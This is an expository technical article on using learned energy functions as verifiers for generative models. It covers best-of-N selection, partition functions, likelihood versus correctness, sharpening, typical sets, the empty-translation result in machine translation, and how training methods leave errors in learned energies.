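# Learned Energy Functions as Verifiers for Generative Models, and How to Measure Their Agreement with Task Success

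## What does it mean to use an energy function as a verifier?

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce similar outputs, such as text, images, routes through a maze or completed puzzles. Most generative models are partly random, so running one repeatedly on the same problem can produce many different candidates, some right and some wrong. A learned energy function gives each candidate a number, with lower numbers for candidates the model ranks higher. If low energy reliably went with right answers, a user could sample many candidates, keep the one with the lowest energy, and get a better answer than from a single run, without any outside check.

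A verifier is any procedure that rates candidates so that a user can select, accept or reject them. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, defines a verifier as a map from a context and a candidate to a rating. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition for image generators. An energy function already has this form, but the definition doesn't guarantee that its ratings are good. Good ratings agree with the ground truth, which is the task's own test of an output, such as whether a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall or whether the final number is right.

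The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N: draw N candidates independently and return the one with the highest rating. With an energy function, the rating is minus the energy. Oracle selection uses the ground truth to choose among the same N candidates, so no verifier can do better. This upper limit can be very high. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, and found that oracle selection would solve 98.9% of the tasks. The pool nearly always contained a correct attempt, and the difficulty was in identifying it.

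### Why not check the answer directly?

In mathematics and programming, it is often easy to check an answer directly by comparing the final number or running unit tests. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) argue in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* that the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models works only where rules can verify answers this way, which excludes most kinds of problem. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) describes the same limitation and a line of work that responds by building rewards from a model's own signals, such as its certainty.

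Task success is hard to verify in robotics. Wan and colleagues point out that a robot's sensors give only imperfect evidence of whether it has finished a task, and that test runs on real hardware take time. Often the robot must also evaluate an action before taking it, because one wrong movement can damage the machine. Ma and colleagues got large gains with images by selecting samples with the evaluation metric itself, but even there they present the result as a proof of concept, because the details of the final evaluation are usually not available in advance.

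*VFScale* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model's own energy to check its solutions to mazes and Sudoku, rather than training a separate network as the verifier. The paper notes that separate verifier networks often need extensive labelled data, which is particularly hard to get for reasoning tasks.

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one (anyone can trace a proposed path through a maze), and Gladstone and colleagues argue that learned verifiers can therefore generalise better than learned generators. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because this advantage applies to checkers that use the actual rules, whereas a learned energy function has only learned an approximation of them. Wan and colleagues raise a related worry about signals that a model computes about itself. These are the easiest ratings to obtain, but they describe the model, so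 they relate only indirectly to task success.

### From energy to probability

Write $x$ for the problem and $y$ for a candidate answer. An energy-based model turns energies into probabilities like this:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-E(x,y))}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\exp(-E(x,y')).$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the minus sign makes low energy correspond to high probability. The partition function $Z(x)$ sums the exponentials over every possible answer (or integrates them, if answers are continuous), and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Dai and Du (2026) show in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* how much of the field fits this formula. We can picture the energies of all possible answers as a landscape whose minima are the most probable states (*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, 2026).

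The partition function is usually intractable to compute. A standard Sudoku with 50 blank cells has $9^{50}$ possible fillings, about $5\times10^{47}$, and $Z(x)$ has a term for each. Some models have enough structure to make the sum tractable, but a general neural network does not. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) therefore describes these models as giving probabilities only up to an unknown constant.

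For two answers to the same problem, the unknown constant does no harm. Dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_2\mid x)}=\exp\big(E(x,y_2)-E(x,y_1)\big),$$

and $Z(x)$ cancels. An answer whose energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever $Z(x)$ happens to be.

The formula can also turn probabilities into energies. If a model already assigns probabilities, its negative log-likelihood $E(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x)$ is an energy, because $\exp(-E)$ is then the probability itself and $Z(x)=1$. A language model, for example, generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each with a probability that depends on what came before, so the energy of the whole answer is the sum of the tokens' negative log probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the answer has probability 0.1 and energy $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$.

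### A small Sudoku with three candidates

In a 4×4 Sudoku, each row, column and 2×2 box must contain each of the digits 1 to 4 once. In this example, the first row is 1 2 3 4, the second is 3 4 1 2, the third begins 2 1, and the other six cells are blank. The puzzle has only one solution. Suppose a model proposes three ways to complete it, with the energies below (invented for the example).

| Candidate | Third row | Fourth row | Learned energy | Rule penalty |
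|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 1 4 3 | 4 3 2 1 | 2.3 | 0 |
| B | 2 1 4 3 | 4 3 1 2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| C | 2 1 4 4 | 4 3 2 1 | 5.1 | 6 |

Candidate A is the solution. Candidate B has two 1s in the third column and two 2s in the fourth, but its rows and boxes are all valid. A model that learned the row and box constraints better than the column constraints could easily produce energies like these. Best-of-3 returns B because it has the lowest energy, while oracle selection returns A. The energy correctly ranks the badly broken grid C last, but this doesn't help because it still ranks B ahead of A.

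The energy in the last column of the table requires no learning. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) builds an energy for Sudoku partly from the rules. For each digit in every row, column and box, it subtracts one from the number of times the digit occurs and squares the result. The table gives the sum of these squares, which is zero only for a legal grid. The full energy also compares the grid with the known solution, so it can only be computed by someone who already has the answer. The rule-based penalty is equivalent to the ground truth, and it can be written down because Sudoku's rules are easy to state. The case for a learned energy is strongest for tasks where nobody can state the rules this way.

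### Energies inside diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an output by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Training mixes a real example $y$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $y_t=\alpha_t y+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where $t$ sets the amount of noise, and fits a network to predict $\epsilon$ from the mixture. Dai and Du derive the best possible prediction (the problem $x$ stays fixed throughout, so it drops out of the notation):

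$$\epsilon^{*}(y_t,t)=-\sigma_t\nabla\log p_t(y_t)=\sigma_t\nabla E(y_t,t).$$

The gradient of the log-probability, $\nabla\log p_t$, is called the score function. It equals minus the gradient of the energy, and the partition function $Z$ drops out because it does not depend on $y$. A diffusion model therefore learns the gradient of the energy at each point, but an ordinary one does not output the energy itself.

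This is awkward for a verifier, which needs energy values. In principle, one could find the difference in energy between two answers by adding up the gradients along a path from one to the other. But the total depends on the path unless the network's outputs are the gradient of some function, and as Dai and Du note, nothing constrains an ordinary network's outputs to be one.

The remedy is to have the network output a single number, the energy, and differentiate it to get the noise prediction. The training objective stays the same. Zhang and colleagues build VFScale this way and use the energies directly to compare candidates. According to Dai and Du, this design requires an extra backward pass through the network to get the score function, and training involves second derivatives that take a lot of compute and are sometimes unstable. The samples have been about as good as those of ordinary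 diffusion models. Each noise level has its own energy landscape and partition function, so it is safest to compare candidates at the same level.

### When the order of the energies is enough

Best-of-N uses only the order of the energies. In the Sudoku example, adding 10 to all three energies or doubling them leaves the choice unchanged. The same holds for reward models, which are networks that rate a language model's responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states that learning the reward up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that preserves the order, is sufficient for choosing among outputs.

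Dai and Du give a formula that makes this visible. If the generator produces $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ and ties never occur, best-of-N returns it with probability

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y\mid x)=N\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,F_x(y)^{N-1},$$

where $F_x(y)$ is the share of the generator's outputs whose energy is at least as high as that of $y$. The energy enters only through this share, which is a rank. With $N=100$, an output that beats 99% of the others becomes about 37 times as likely as before, while a middling output practically vanishes. The formula works identically when the ranking is wrong, so a bad output near the top of the ranking gets the same boost as a good one.

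*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for any generator and any N, a verifier that orders all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-N. It also shows that this does not carry over to training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one.

Accepting or rejecting a single answer is harder. Suppose the Sudoku model had produced only candidate B, with an energy of 2.0. Deciding whether 2.0 is low enough requires a threshold, which the formula for $p(y\mid x)$ does not determine. Adding any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the problem to $E(x,y)$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$. Two equally good models could therefore give B energies of 2 and 200. For the same reason, energies are unreliable for comparing answers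 to different problems, for example when a user wants to know which of a thousand answers most need checking.

LeCun (2006) set out these demands as a ladder in teaching slides on energy-based models:

- To make a decision, the correct answer must have the lowest energy.
- To rank answers, the energies must put them in the right order.
- To detect whether a given answer fits at all, the energy must rise as the answer gets worse.
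- To estimate probabilities, the differences between energies must be exactly right.

LeCun adds that energies come in arbitrary units, so those of two separately trained systems cannot simply be combined.

This problem occurs in practice with reward models. *Poolwise* (2026) split 356 single-turn prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated responses, at the median prompt length. All 17 released reward models gave lower average scores to responses on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Part of that drop could be real, since longer prompts may get worse answers. But for 10 of the 17 models, it clearly exceeded the drop in human ratings, so a single cut-off would treat long and short prompts differently for reasons that have little to do with quality.

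*Hitchhiker's guide on the relation of Energy-Based Models with other generative models* (2024) explains that noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the model to tell real data from artificial noise, can estimate the missing constant, the partition function, under certain assumptions. Score matching, the method behind diffusion models, cannot estimate it because it fits only the gradient. Even the exact probability of an output is different from the probability that the output is correct.

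### Three kinds of energy

People use the word "energy" for numbers that measure different things, which causes much confusion. An energy fitted to data measures how typical an output is of the training examples. A language model's negative log-likelihood and the energy of a standard diffusion model are both of this kind. Training doesn't label outputs as right or wrong, so any link between energy and correctness has to come from the data. If all the training examples are solved Sudokus, typical grids will tend to be legal, but typicality is a weaker sign of correctness when the examples are ordinary web pages.

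When an energy function is trained on correctness labels, the training objective links its energy to correctness. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to solve puzzles by changing its internal states to lower a learned energy. The training compares the answers decoded from those states with the known solution. A further term encourages the process to settle when the answer is correct and discourages it from settling when the answer is wrong. Given several candidates, the system returns the one with the lowest energy, without using a separate verifier. Chen and colleagues consider this approach more general than an earlier method whose energies come from each task's rules.

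These two kinds overlap. VFScale begins as a diffusion model fitted to solved puzzles, but its training also uses deliberately corrupted solutions and raises their energy the further they are from the right answer. That distance is a form of correctness label, even though nobody labels the solutions by hand.

A language model's rating of a finished answer provides another kind of energy. Kwok and colleagues give a language model the task and two completed attempts, and prompt it to rate the correctness of each on a 20-level scale. They then average all the possible ratings, weighted by probability, instead of taking the most probable one, because single ratings tied in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. The negative of this average is an energy in the sense used here. It has no partition function and is not meant to be a probability of the answer. The same language model can thus supply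 two energies for one answer, the negative log-likelihood of generating it and the negative of its average rating, and the two can be lowest for different candidates.

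## Would a perfectly learned likelihood rank answers by correctness?

A wrong answer that is common would get low energy even if training had worked perfectly. Suppose a model has learned its likelihood without error, so that $p(y\mid x)$ is exactly the share of cases in which answer $y$ follows problem $x$ in the population the training data come from. The energy is $-\log p(y\mid x)$, so ranking answers by energy ranks them by how common they are.

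Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that high probability means typical rather than correct. A perfectly learned likelihood therefore works as a verifier only where right answers are more common than wrong ones. This must hold for individual outputs, meaning specific strings of tokens or grids of numbers, because the model assigns probabilities to those.

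### When the most common answer is right

If a Sudoku has a unique solution and the training data contains no mistakes, the correct grid has probability 1 and energy 0, and every other grid has probability 0 and infinite energy. Best-of-N then returns the solution whenever it is among the samples. The correct answer can also rank first when the data contains many mistakes, as long as they differ from one another. For example, if 30% of the training answers to a question are right and no single wrong answer has a share above 5%, the right answer is at least six times as probable as any other and so has the lowest energy.

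Giving every wrong answer infinite energy makes a near miss look the same as nonsense. Diffusion models avoid this because their training adds noise. If $y^{*}$ is the only answer in the data, its noisy versions $\alpha_t y^{*}+\sigma_t\epsilon$ form a Gaussian cloud around $\alpha_t y^{*}$. For a candidate $y$ scaled in the same way, the perfectly learned energy is

$$E(\alpha_t y,t)=\frac{\alpha_t^2\,\lVert y-y^{*}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant},$$

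which grows with the squared distance from the solution. In the 4×4 Sudoku above, grid C has one wrong cell and grid B has two, so C gets lower energy than B, although C has the higher rule penalty (6 against 4). The solution, A, comes first either way. So even a perfect energy of this kind measures closeness to the known answer, which is not quite the same as how badly a grid breaks the rules.

A perfectly learned likelihood may not rank answers by correctness when a problem has several right answers. A maze may have many legal routes to the exit, but the program that produced the training data may have recorded only the shortest. A perfect likelihood then gives a longer legal route probability zero, the same as a route through a wall.

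### Many wordings of one right answer

In language, a right answer usually has many wordings, and each wording is a separate output with its own probability. Suppose a right answer has six wordings with probability 0.10 each, while the wrong answers have one wording with probability 0.15 and five with 0.05 each. A single sample is right 60% of the time, but the output with the lowest energy is the one with probability 0.15, which is wrong.

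One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all outputs that mean the same thing. The right answer then has 0.60, and no wrong answer can have more than 0.40. This requires recognising equivalent answers, which is easy for a final number and hard for an essay.

A widespread misconception can still rank first after the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer are added up. If 55% of the texts that answer a question repeat the same mistake, a perfect model assigns that mistake a probability of 55% and ranks it above the correct answer. Training an imperfect model on more text with the same mix of answers would only bring its estimate closer to 55%.

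### How sharpening changes the share of right answers

Best-of-N shifts the output towards low energy. Sharpening does so more smoothly: it raises every probability to a power $a$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Leaving out the fixed problem $x$,

$$p_a(y)=\frac{p(y)^a}{Z_a},\qquad Z_a=\sum_{y'}p(y')^a.$$

This multiplies all the energies by $a$. At $a=1$ nothing changes, and as $a$ grows, probability concentrates on the output with the lowest energy.

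Let $c(y)$ be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and write $\mathbb{E}_a$ for an average under $p_a$. The share of right outputs is then $\mathbb{E}_a[c]$. The derivative of $p(y)^a$ with respect to $a$ is $p(y)^a\log p(y)$, and the derivative of $\log Z_a$ is $\mathbb{E}_a[\log p]$, so

$$\frac{d}{da}\,p_a(y)=p_a(y)\big(\log p(y)-\mathbb{E}_a[\log p]\big).$$

Multiplying by $c(y)$ and summing over all outputs gives

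$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb{E}_a[c]=\mathbb{E}_a[c\log p]-\mathbb{E}_a[c]\,\mathbb{E}_a[\log p]=\operatorname{Cov}_a(c,\log p).$$

Sharpening therefore raises the share of right answers exactly when correctness and log-probability have a positive covariance. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) states the identity for any property of the output. If the property is $\log p$ itself, the covariance is a variance, which is never negative, so sharpening never lowers the average log-probability, even if it lowers the share of right answers.

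Because $c$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance has a simple form. If $q_a$ is the share of right outputs, it equals

$$q_a(1-q_a)\big(\mathbb{E}_a[\log p\mid\text{right}]-\mathbb{E}_a[\log p\mid\text{wrong}]\big).$$

So a little more sharpening helps when right outputs have lower average energy than wrong ones. These averages are taken under $p_a$, which itself changes with $a$, so the effect can reverse. It does so in the example with six right wordings:

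| Exponent $a$ | Right wordings together | Most common wrong wording | Other wrong wordings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| 4 | 53% | 45% | 3% |
| 8 | 19% | 81% | 0.1% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At $a=1$, every right wording has energy 2.30 and the wrong ones average 2.58, so sharpening at first raises the share of right answers. It mostly removes the rare wrong wordings, which leaves the common one as a growing share of the wrong outputs. By $a=4$, the average energy of the wrong outputs has fallen to 1.96. The share of right answers peaks just below $a=2$, is back at 60% when $a=3$, and then falls towards zero. A positive covariance at $a=1$ therefore doesn't guarantee that stronger sharpening will help.

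Best-of-N has the same problem. It returns a right answer if at least one sample is right and none is the common wrong wording, which happens with probability $0.85^N-0.25^N$. This probability falls from 66% for two samples to 52% for four and 7% for sixteen. With four samples, oracle selection would succeed 97% of the time.

The identity applies to whole outputs. Lowering a language model's sampling temperature instead raises token probabilities to a power and rescales them at each step. Zenn and Geiping show that this generally gives a different distribution from raising the probabilities of whole outputs to the same power. The sign of the covariance has to be measured, and for responses to the same prompt they found correlations scattered symmetrically around zero.

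### The most probable output can be untypical

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 20 flips is 20 heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. But this sequence has a probability of only 0.08%, while the probability of getting 13, 14 or 15 heads is more than 53% (*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, 2026). Twenty heads is 161 times as probable as any particular sequence with 14 heads, but there are 38,760 sequences with 14 heads.

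Information theory has a name for the sequences one should expect. The typical set contains those whose average energy per symbol is close to the entropy $H$, which is the expected energy per symbol. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) gives the condition, for $n$ flips and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, as

$$2^{-n(H+\varepsilon)}\le p(y_1,\dots,y_n)\le 2^{-n(H-\varepsilon)}.$$

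With enough flips, the typical set holds nearly all of the probability. For the 70% coin, $H$ is 0.88 bits per flip. The most probable sequence, 20 heads, has an energy of only 0.51 bits per flip, which is too low to be typical. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes that the typical set often leaves out the most likely sequence.

If best-of-N rates samples by likelihood, it selects the most probable sequence it draws. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 20 flips is all heads. A single run gives that sequence about once in 1,250 tries, but the best of 1,000 runs would be all heads 55% of the time. This kind of selection becomes a problem when the most probable output is useless.

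When outputs vary in length, a rare output can still be more probable than any single output of a common length. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes random strings of the letters a and b in which all strings of the same length are equally probable. Suppose that the empty string turns up once in 1,000 runs and a string of length 20 turns up half the time. There are about a million strings of length 20, so each has a probability of roughly one in two million. The empty string is then about 2,000 times as probable as any one of them.

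Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, calculate how little bad data it takes to make a bad output the most probable one. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples is replaced with ten equally likely bad outputs. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, each has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/20$ and each bad output has probability $\varepsilon/10$, so a bad output is most probable only if $\varepsilon$ is above one third. But a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and then any $\varepsilon$ above $7.9\times10^{-30}$ is enough. In that case, if one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfectly trained model's most probable output would be bad, even though sampling from the model would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion runs.

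The same paper has an example in which low energy tracks correctness very well. Each word in a set of good 100-word stories is misspelled with probability 1/10. A sample from a perfect model has ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this probability as $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) But each misspelled version of a story is less probable than the clean one, because the probability of misspelling is divided among many possible versions. The most probable output therefore has no errors, and best-of-N would tend to choose the samples with the fewest.

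A perfectly learned likelihood is a good verifier only when mistakes are more varied than right answers. It therefore works better for short factual and mathematical answers than for essays and translations.

### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a case of this in machine translation. Translation systems normally use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising partial translations and extends them one token at a time. It is fast, but it can miss the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne built a search that is guaranteed to find it. Adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could safely discard any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one it had found.

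For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German translation under a translation model was empty. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. Beam search, which kept ten partial translations at a time, scored 30.3. It missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, which is largely why it scored better. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

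Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model had failed to learn what an adequate translation is. They also tried dividing the log-probability by the length, a common correction for the bias towards short outputs. This fixed the lengths, but the translations with the highest corrected likelihood were still no better than those from ordinary beam search. On the roughly half of the test set where they could run exact search, it scored 36.4, against 37.0 for beam search.

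Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the practice of choosing the most probable output. They trained models for six translation directions and drew 1,000 samples per sentence. On held-out sentences from the training domain, the distinct translations among the samples together covered an average of only 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability, depending on the direction. An empty translation appeared among the samples for 7.2% to 29.1% of the sentences, usually just once. The samples matched human translations reasonably well in length and word choice, and more closely than beam search outputs did. The models had learned a good deal about translation, even though their most probable outputs were close to arbitrary.

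They recommend an older rule, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the candidate that is most similar on average to the other samples:

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{h}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}u\big(y^{(s)},h\big).$$

Here $u$ measures the similarity between two translations, and $S$ is the number of samples. An empty translation scores low because it resembles almost no other translation. The rule generalizes adding up the probabilities of equivalent wordings by also counting answers that are only partly alike. If $u$ counts only exact matches, the rule reduces to choosing the most probable output, so likelihood is the right rating when only an exact match has any value.

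With 30 samples, the rule averaged 30.2 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 29.4 for beam search and 34.8 for oracle selection. On test sentences from other sources, the rule averaged 28.8, beam search 28.6 and oracle selection 32.0. For translation between English and German, the rule did worse than beam search. The rule avoids the empty translation but misses most of the possible gain from choosing among samples.

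Yoshida and colleagues later used exact search to find the most probable responses of language models with 7 billion parameters. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts with LLaMA, a model without instruction training, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions trained to follow instructions. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA's most probable response was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer, which fits the favourable case. In a translation model, the most probable output of a given length, tested up to 12 tokens, was nearly always fluent if that length was sufficient. So the low-energy region contained good translations, but a few useless outputs had even lower energy.

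A perfect model might not rank the empty translation first. *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (2021) points out that Stahlberg and Byrne's models saw no empty translations in training, so a perfect model would have given the empty translation zero probability. The models probably overestimated its probability slightly, which was enough to rank it first because so many good translations shared the remaining probability.

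### Densities change with the choice of variables

For continuous outputs such as images or robot movements, a model gives a probability density, meaning probability per unit of volume. This density depends on how we describe the output. Suppose a program draws squares with sides between 1 and 3 centimetres, with all lengths equally likely. If we describe the squares by side length, they all have the same density and so the same energy. If we describe them by area, a square with side 1 has three times the density of a square with side 3, and so lower energy, because a small change in side length changes the area of a smaller square less. The squares and their probabilities are the same in both cases.

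In general, if an invertible function $f$ re-expresses the output, the density becomes

$$p_{f(Y)}(f(y))=p_Y(y)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\right|^{-1}.$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space near $y$. Unlike the partition function, it usually differs between two candidates, so it can reverse their order.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that re-expressing outputs can put them in almost any order by density. For any continuous rating $s(y)$ that stays above some positive number, some re-expression gives each output $y$ a density equal to $s(y)$. The proof changes only the last coordinate, stretching it by $p(y)/s(y)$ at each point, which divides the old density $p(y)$ by that factor and leaves $s(y)$. They also show that fixing the overall distribution in advance doesn't prevent reordering, because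 in two or more dimensions a re-expression can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the distribution unchanged.

Their paper, which is about detecting unusual inputs, gives the example of an image made almost entirely of nearly black pixels. About one pixel in 1,000 is white and looks like an exception. But the dark shades occupy a volume of colour space 1,000 times as large as the white ones, so both have the same density, and a perfect density model can't single out the white pixels.

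The theorem shows that a good density ranking depends on the variables suiting the task, which perfect learning doesn't ensure. It doesn't show that density rankings are usually wrong, because in practice nobody chooses variables to make a verifier fail, and everyone who works with a given image model uses the same pixels. The argument doesn't apply directly to discrete data such as text or Sudoku grids, although Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices, such as how to divide text into tokens, can have a similar effect.

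A ratio of two densities for the same output avoids the problem, because the stretching factor cancels. Le Lan and Dinh discuss ratios between the density of normal data and a background density, which requires an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. For a verifier, the natural ratio compares right outputs with wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid y)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid y)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\cdot\frac{p(y\mid\text{right})}{p(y\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

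Ranking answers by this ratio puts them in the same order as ranking them by their probability of being correct. But a likelihood fitted to unlabelled data isn't enough to compute the ratio, which requires information about which outputs are wrong.

### House numbers among the animals

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether image models give low likelihood to unfamiliar images. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the energy in bits divided by the number of color values in the image, so lower values mean higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. With 3,072 color values per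 image, the house numbers had on average about 3,300 bits less energy than the new CIFAR-10 photographs, so the model gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihood.

Two other types of model behaved the same way. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on pictures of clothing, it also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing (1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958, where lower means more likely). The gap was there throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed it. When a model was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give the animals and vehicles a higher likelihood. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

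Their explanation is that house numbers sit inside the CIFAR-10 distribution, with roughly the same average pixel values and less variation around them. If two collections have the same mean, the difference in their average log-density is approximately

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big[\nabla^2\log p\,(\Sigma_{\text{new}}-\Sigma_{\text{train}})\big],$$

where the matrices $\Sigma$ describe how much the images vary. Near a peak, the log-density curves downwards, so a collection with less variation gets a higher average. Reducing the contrast of images, which moves them towards plain grey, did raise their likelihood.

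Continuous distributions can behave like the biased coin. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. Similarly, a plain grey image has a very high density but is almost never sampled. Later work therefore proposed testing for typicality, which rejects outputs with unusually low energy as well as those with unusually high energy. Le Lan and Dinh show that re-expressing the variables defeats this test too.

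Researchers disagree about whether a perfect model would also give the house numbers high likelihood. Le Lan and Dinh describe a competing study that assumes the two collections never overlap. Under that assumption, a perfect model of one collection would give the other zero density, so the high likelihoods must come from errors in the trained models. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise in the images makes the collections overlap. Overlap makes the density of the house numbers positive, but not necessarily high. The measurements by Nalisnick and colleagues are therefore better evidence of errors in trained models than of a limit on perfect ones, and the case for such a limit in continuous outputs depends mainly on the re-expression argument.

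## How does training leave errors in a learned energy?

A verifier relies on differences in energy between candidates. Most training methods fit these differences only indirectly, for example through gradients or by contrasting real examples with fake ones, and each method leaves some differences poorly determined. The learned energy therefore differs from the one that perfect training would produce, and this misestimation causes it to misrank candidates.

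### Sampling chains that stop too early

Maximum likelihood training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to make the training examples as probable as possible. Dai and Du derive the gradient of its loss, the average negative log-likelihood (the problem $x$ again drops out):

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{model}}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(y)].$$

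Training lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of negative samples, which are drawn from the model. When the model matches the data, these two effects cancel on average and the energy stops changing.

Drawing outputs from the model is the hard part. The usual method, Langevin dynamics, starts from some initial output and repeatedly applies

$$y\leftarrow y-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\nabla E_\theta(y)+\varepsilon z,$$

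where $z$ is Gaussian noise and $\varepsilon$ sets the step size. Each step moves downhill with some random jitter. A very long chain of small steps gives nearly correct samples, but training needs new samples at every update, so researchers often keep the chains short.

The energy then adapts to the length of the chain. Suppose the chains start at a distance of 10 from the data, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the energy has a constant slope in between. In 100 steps, a slope of 20 carries a chain the whole distance, so the energy at the starting point is 200 higher than at the data. With the same data but 1,000 steps, a slope of 2 is enough, and the difference is only 20. A chain run for longer than in training could also go past the data into a region where the energy is even lower, because no negative sample got there during training.

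In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) found that short chains produced realistic images, but much longer chains produced oversaturated images with significantly lower energy than real photographs. They report the same defect in every earlier model of this type. The defect is easy to miss because the average energies of real images and short-chain samples balanced after only a few updates.

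Nijkamp and colleagues obtained realistic images from long chains by tuning the noise, running 500 steps per update and continuing each chain from where it had stopped at the previous update. A companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), instead keeps the short-chain sampler and discards the distribution that the energy defines. That works for generating images but not for verification, which requires that distribution.

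Some methods start the Langevin chains from real examples, but the chains rarely cross from one low-energy basin to another. If 90% of the training examples lie in one basin, about 90% of the negative samples will too, however deep the model has made each basin. The two averages in the gradient then cancel, so training does not correct a wrong difference in depth between the basins. A second network can supply the negative samples instead, but Dai and Du note that such samplers tend to miss some of the model's low-energy regions, and the energy there stays too low.

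### Two basins with the wrong depths

Score matching avoids sampling from the model. It fits the gradient of the energy by minimising the Fisher divergence,

$$J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}\big\lVert\nabla E_\theta(y)-\nabla E_{\text{data}}(y)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $E_{\text{data}}$ is the true energy. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but it can be very close to zero when they are quite different.

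Suppose 90% of the data come from a Gaussian centred at −6 and 10% from one centred at 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. Near each centre, the other Gaussian contributes almost nothing, so up to a shared constant the energy is

$$E(y)\approx\tfrac12(y+6)^2-\log 0.9\quad\text{on the left},\qquad E(y)\approx\tfrac12(y-6)^2-\log 0.1\quad\text{on the right}.$$

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 appear only in the constants, which disappear when we take the gradient. The left basin is deeper by $\log 9$, or about 2.2 nats (a nat is one unit of energy when the logarithms are natural). Swapping the weights makes the right basin deeper by 2.2 nats instead. But the mean squared difference over the data between the gradients before and after the swap is about $2.4\times10^{-7}$, compared with a mean squared gradient of about 1. The gradients differ noticeably only near the midpoint, and about one data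 point in 3.5 million falls between −1 and 1.

This error can make a verifier prefer wrong outputs. Suppose outputs in the left basin are correct and those in the right basin are incorrect, and we draw one output from each. The correct output has the lower energy in about 98% of pairs with the true weights, but in only about 2% with the weights swapped.

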